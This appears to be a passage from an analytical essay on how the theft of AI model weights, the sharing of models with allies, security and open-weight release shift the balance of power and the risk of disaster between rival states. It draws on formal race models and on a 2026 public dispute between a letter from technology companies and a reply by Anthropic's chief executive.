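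In the model, a state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −1 if there is a disaster, and −e if it loses, where e is the enmity between the two states and lies between 0 and 1. When enmity is high and the level 1 technology works fairly well, a laggard at level 1 deploys it despite the risk of disaster. Reaching level 2 would let the laggard deploy equally capable technology more safely, which lowers the overall risk. When enmity is lower or the level 1 technology is poor, a laggard at level 1 waits, and reaching level 2 raises the overall risk.

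Under certain conditions, the outcome depends on enmity multiplied by the effectiveness of the level 1 technology. If deploying technology one level below a state's knowledge carries a 1% risk of disaster, neither state takes any risk when this product is 0.02 or less. Above 0.02, a tie is more dangerous than a gap, but this reverses once the product passes a second, higher threshold.

Stafford and colleagues come closest to discussing theft when they ask what would happen if great powers could no longer keep secrets. They expect two hostile states with equal knowledge to take fewer risks than they would if one were behind. But they warn that openness could make harmless laggards capable, and that a state with a temporary lead might take more risks to exploit it before losing it. They suspect that more competitors would make things worse.

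The calming effect probably applies better to stolen methods than to stolen weights. In the model, a state can't deploy anything above its own knowledge level, and its caution after catching up comes from understanding the technology better. A state that steals weights may have a level 2 system with only level 1 knowledge. The model doesn't allow this combination, but its logic suggests that the combination would be more dangerous than either a gap or a tie. The danger is somewhat reduced because the thief can test the stolen system by running it, and the system may keep the developer's safety training.

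Stealing safety methods may not help either. Stafford and colleagues find that making a technology slightly safer can increase the overall risk, because states then deploy versions they would otherwise have considered too dangerous. A thief that learned just enough to feel confident could do the same.

### Learning how close a rival is

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study what states know about each other. Each of two states has a capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety costs performance, so its performance is k = x − s. Its chance of winning against a rival with performance k′ is

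e^(mk) / (e^(mk) + e^(mk′))

Here m measures how decisive a small lead is. When m is near zero, the race is almost a matter of luck, and when it is very large, the better-performing state nearly always wins. The winner deploys the technology and, with probability s, avoids a disaster.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which states know neither side's capability, only their own, or both sides'. When both are revealed, states that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, but states that discover they are close cut back on safety to win. In one worked case, m must be above about 6 for revealing both capabilities to make the race more dangerous than keeping them private.

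The American and Soviet missile race shows how not knowing a rival's strength can be dangerous. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, partly because Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the United States built missiles quickly. In 1961, the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles, compared with its own 40. Better spying on the Soviet programme might have slowed the race.

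Stealing a rival's model narrows the capability gap as well as revealing how good the model is. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader's safety level equals the capability gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9 and a gap of 0.45, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. If a theft halved the gap and both sides knew it, that chance would rise to 75%. In a race decided mostly by luck, the same theft would do less harm because neither side would gain much from reducing safety.

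Emery-Xu and colleagues leave spying to future work, and a secret theft matches none of the situations they study. The thief knows both sides' capabilities, while the victim wrongly believes it is far ahead. The victim might therefore be more careful than it would be if it knew about the theft, at least until it finds out.

In a version of the race where the loser's deployments also affect the risk of disaster, each state gets less benefit from its own caution, so both invest less in safety. This version seems to better describe what follows a theft, when two states have the same model and either can cause an accident.

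"Safety Not Guaranteed" finds that a close race can be safer, while Emery-Xu and colleagues find that it can make states reckless. The difference comes largely from what a state gains by catching up. In the first model, it gains understanding that lets it deploy the same capability more safely, whereas in the second it gains only a better chance of winning. A thief who has only the weights is closer to the second case.

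### Giving the model to an ally

A victim that can't undo a theft could respond by deliberately sharing copies of its model. In case (b), the victim and the thief each ended with 40 units, the larger bystander with 21, and the smaller bystander, which was inessential, with 17.

| Victim's response | Power afterwards | Half the total | Inessential state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 40, 40, 21, 17 | 59 | Smaller bystander |
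| Gives the model to the smaller bystander | 40, 40, 21, 40 | 70.5 | Larger bystander |
| Gives the model to both bystanders | 40, 40, 40, 40 | 80 | None |
| Gives the smaller bystander 4 units' worth | 40, 40, 21, 21 | 61 | None |

Giving the model only to the smaller bystander puts the larger one in danger instead. Any two of the three states with 40 units now have a majority, and the larger bystander can't form a majority with any one of them. Giving the model to both bystanders makes all four states essential, since any three can win and no two can.

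A gift worth only four units also protects everyone, but the amount has to be exact. A gift worth five would leave the smaller bystander with 22 units and make the larger one inessential instead. A state that helps one ally should therefore expect others to ask for the same help or try to steal it.

Helping the bystanders reduces the victim's share of the total. The victim has 34% if it does nothing, 28% if it helps the smaller bystander fully, and 25% if it helps both bystanders. But fully helping the smaller bystander also gives the victim a useful partner. Together they were two units short of half before the gift, and afterwards they have more than half, with 80 units out of 141.

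Under the product formula, a copy of the model can raise an ally to 40 units only if the ally has as much compute as the victim. Otherwise, the victim would have to supply chips too, or run the model for the ally on its own chips. Running it for the ally keeps the weights in one place, but the ally depends on a service that the victim can switch off.

Every additional copy also gives thieves another target. The thief in this example already has the current model, but terrorists, criminals and other states may want it, and the thief may want later versions. Suppose four states hold a model and each has a 10% chance of being robbed in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one is robbed is

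1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

If each holder has a 10% chance of being robbed each year, the average wait for a first theft falls from ten years with one holder to about three with four. If the three new holders are allies with weaker security and each has a 20% chance, the yearly risk of at least one theft rises to 54%. These risks may not be independent. If all four use the same security software, one flaw could expose them all. Thefts would then tend to happen together, and the yearly chance of at least one could be as low as 10% if each holder's risk is 10%.

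An ally might need only an older or smaller model to regain its bargaining power, as the four-unit gift suggests. Sharing that model would expose less than sharing the newest one. The pact in "The IAEA Solution" is similar, since the leader shares older discoveries and keeps its lead.

### Does strong security steady the system?

Strong security should prevent some sudden changes in power. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the theft in "AI 2027" to illustrate how leaked weights could set off a race to copy and scale up the system. Security also keeps models away from people who would misuse them, and it preserves the leader's ability to bargain, because rivals have little reason to accept restraint in exchange for something they can steal.

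Securing model weights makes it easier to pause AI development. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw on a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI development is safe as long as capabilities stay within what safety research can handle. A developer that reaches this limit has to be able to pause. After a theft, the victim can pause its own work, but it can't stop the thief from improving the copy.

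On the other hand, security that makes theft rarer also makes each successful theft a bigger shock. In the yearly example, each theft gives a thief that does no research a model about ten times as good as its previous one. If it succeeds only every two years, the jump is about a hundredfold. The thief's own research or access to open-weight models limits the jump. A thief whose own models are eight months behind never improves by more than about 4.7 times in one theft. Strong security therefore stabilizes the balance of power most when a rival can stay fairly close by other means.

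If a rival has no such alternative, security may protect a lead that nobody can close, which could tempt the rival to attack or sabotage the leader's project. Katzke and Futerman also doubt that any project could be perfectly secure, because spies can bribe or blackmail staff. Extreme security measures such as constant surveillance might put off the best researchers. A secret project would also give the few people who controlled it enormous power within their own country.

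Security can also make it harder for rivals to avoid a race if it hides how capable their models are. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Once the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what is safe, a disaster could end both firms' profits. If the risk is low, both firms race. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint is possible, and at high risk, restraint is possible and all-out racing isn't an equilibrium. Restraint is harder to sustain when a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys a model, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

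Their model doesn't include theft, but a rival that could see and copy a hidden AI model would have less to fear from secret progress. Leaving the weights poorly protected is a risky way to reassure rivals, though. Outside inspections would inform rivals more safely, but they wouldn't help anyone catch up, so they wouldn't satisfy a rival that mainly fears the lead itself.

The effect of security on that fear depends on where the lead comes from. If the leader has most of the world's chips, a thief can't overtake it by copying its models, so security matters more for preventing misuse than for protecting the lead. If the leader is ahead only in models, theft may be its rivals' only quick way to regain the ability to block it, so they have more reason to fear strong security.

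### The dispute over open weights

In July 2026, companies argued publicly over a related question after reports that American officials were considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. A group of technology companies responded on 24 July with a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). According to PPC Land, 77 organisations had signed it by the time Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied three days later. Google and OpenAI were among the later signatories, but Anthropic didn't sign.

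The letter presents closed models as a security risk of their own. Intruders can breach them, outsiders may not notice when they fail, and relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". The signatories accept that developers can't take back weights they have released. But they argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that more people can find and repair flaws when the weights are open.

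In his reply, which Anthropic published, Amodei says the company has never called for a ban on open-weight models, and that harmless ones are a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression. This fear doesn't depend on whether the government publishes its weights, since it could train a model in secret for its army and security services. He wants tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

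The two sides are closer on distillation than the dispute suggests. The letter calls it a normal technique that governments shouldn't restrict broadly, but supports targeted measures against unlawful copying of closed models, and Amodei says he wants the same kind. He thinks distillation can bring China within a few months of the American frontier, though not level with it.

Both sides also have money at stake. The Next Web quotes the investor Bill Gurley, who thinks Anthropic held back because open models compete with its business. Many of the signatories have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that run them.

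In the product formula, open release gives every state the same model, so each state's share of AI power equals its share of compute. In the earlier comparison of theft and sabotage, the United States had a model three times as good as everyone else's and 72% of compute, while China had 10% of compute and a bystander had 18%.

| What happens to the new American model | United States | China | Bystander |
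|---|---|---|---|
| Stays secure | 89% | 4% | 7% |
| China steals it | 82% | 11% | 7% |
| The developer releases the weights | 72% | 10% | 18% |

Releasing the model helps the bystander far more than a secret theft by China does, and it leaves China with a slightly smaller share than if China alone had stolen the model. The United States remains predominant in every row, so on AI power alone the other countries couldn't block it even after a release. Nobody would need to steal the released model, but thieves would still want unreleased ones.

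These shares don't measure the risk of misuse by small groups. A group with a few chips has almost no power in a balance-of-power model, but Amodei worries that it could use a capable AI model to make a virus that starts a pandemic. Defending against such a virus could take years, even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that developed COVID-19 vaccines. He therefore rejects the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

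The letter's argument is stronger for software, where defenders can sometimes repair a flaw within days of finding it. Neither the signatories nor Amodei shows that one answer holds for every field. Amodei wants pre-release tests to settle the question for each model. The signatories also support rigorous evaluation but warn against restricting open models too early. Tests in one country can't stop a developer elsewhere from releasing a dangerous model, and Amodei accepts that testing would have to include China to be effective.
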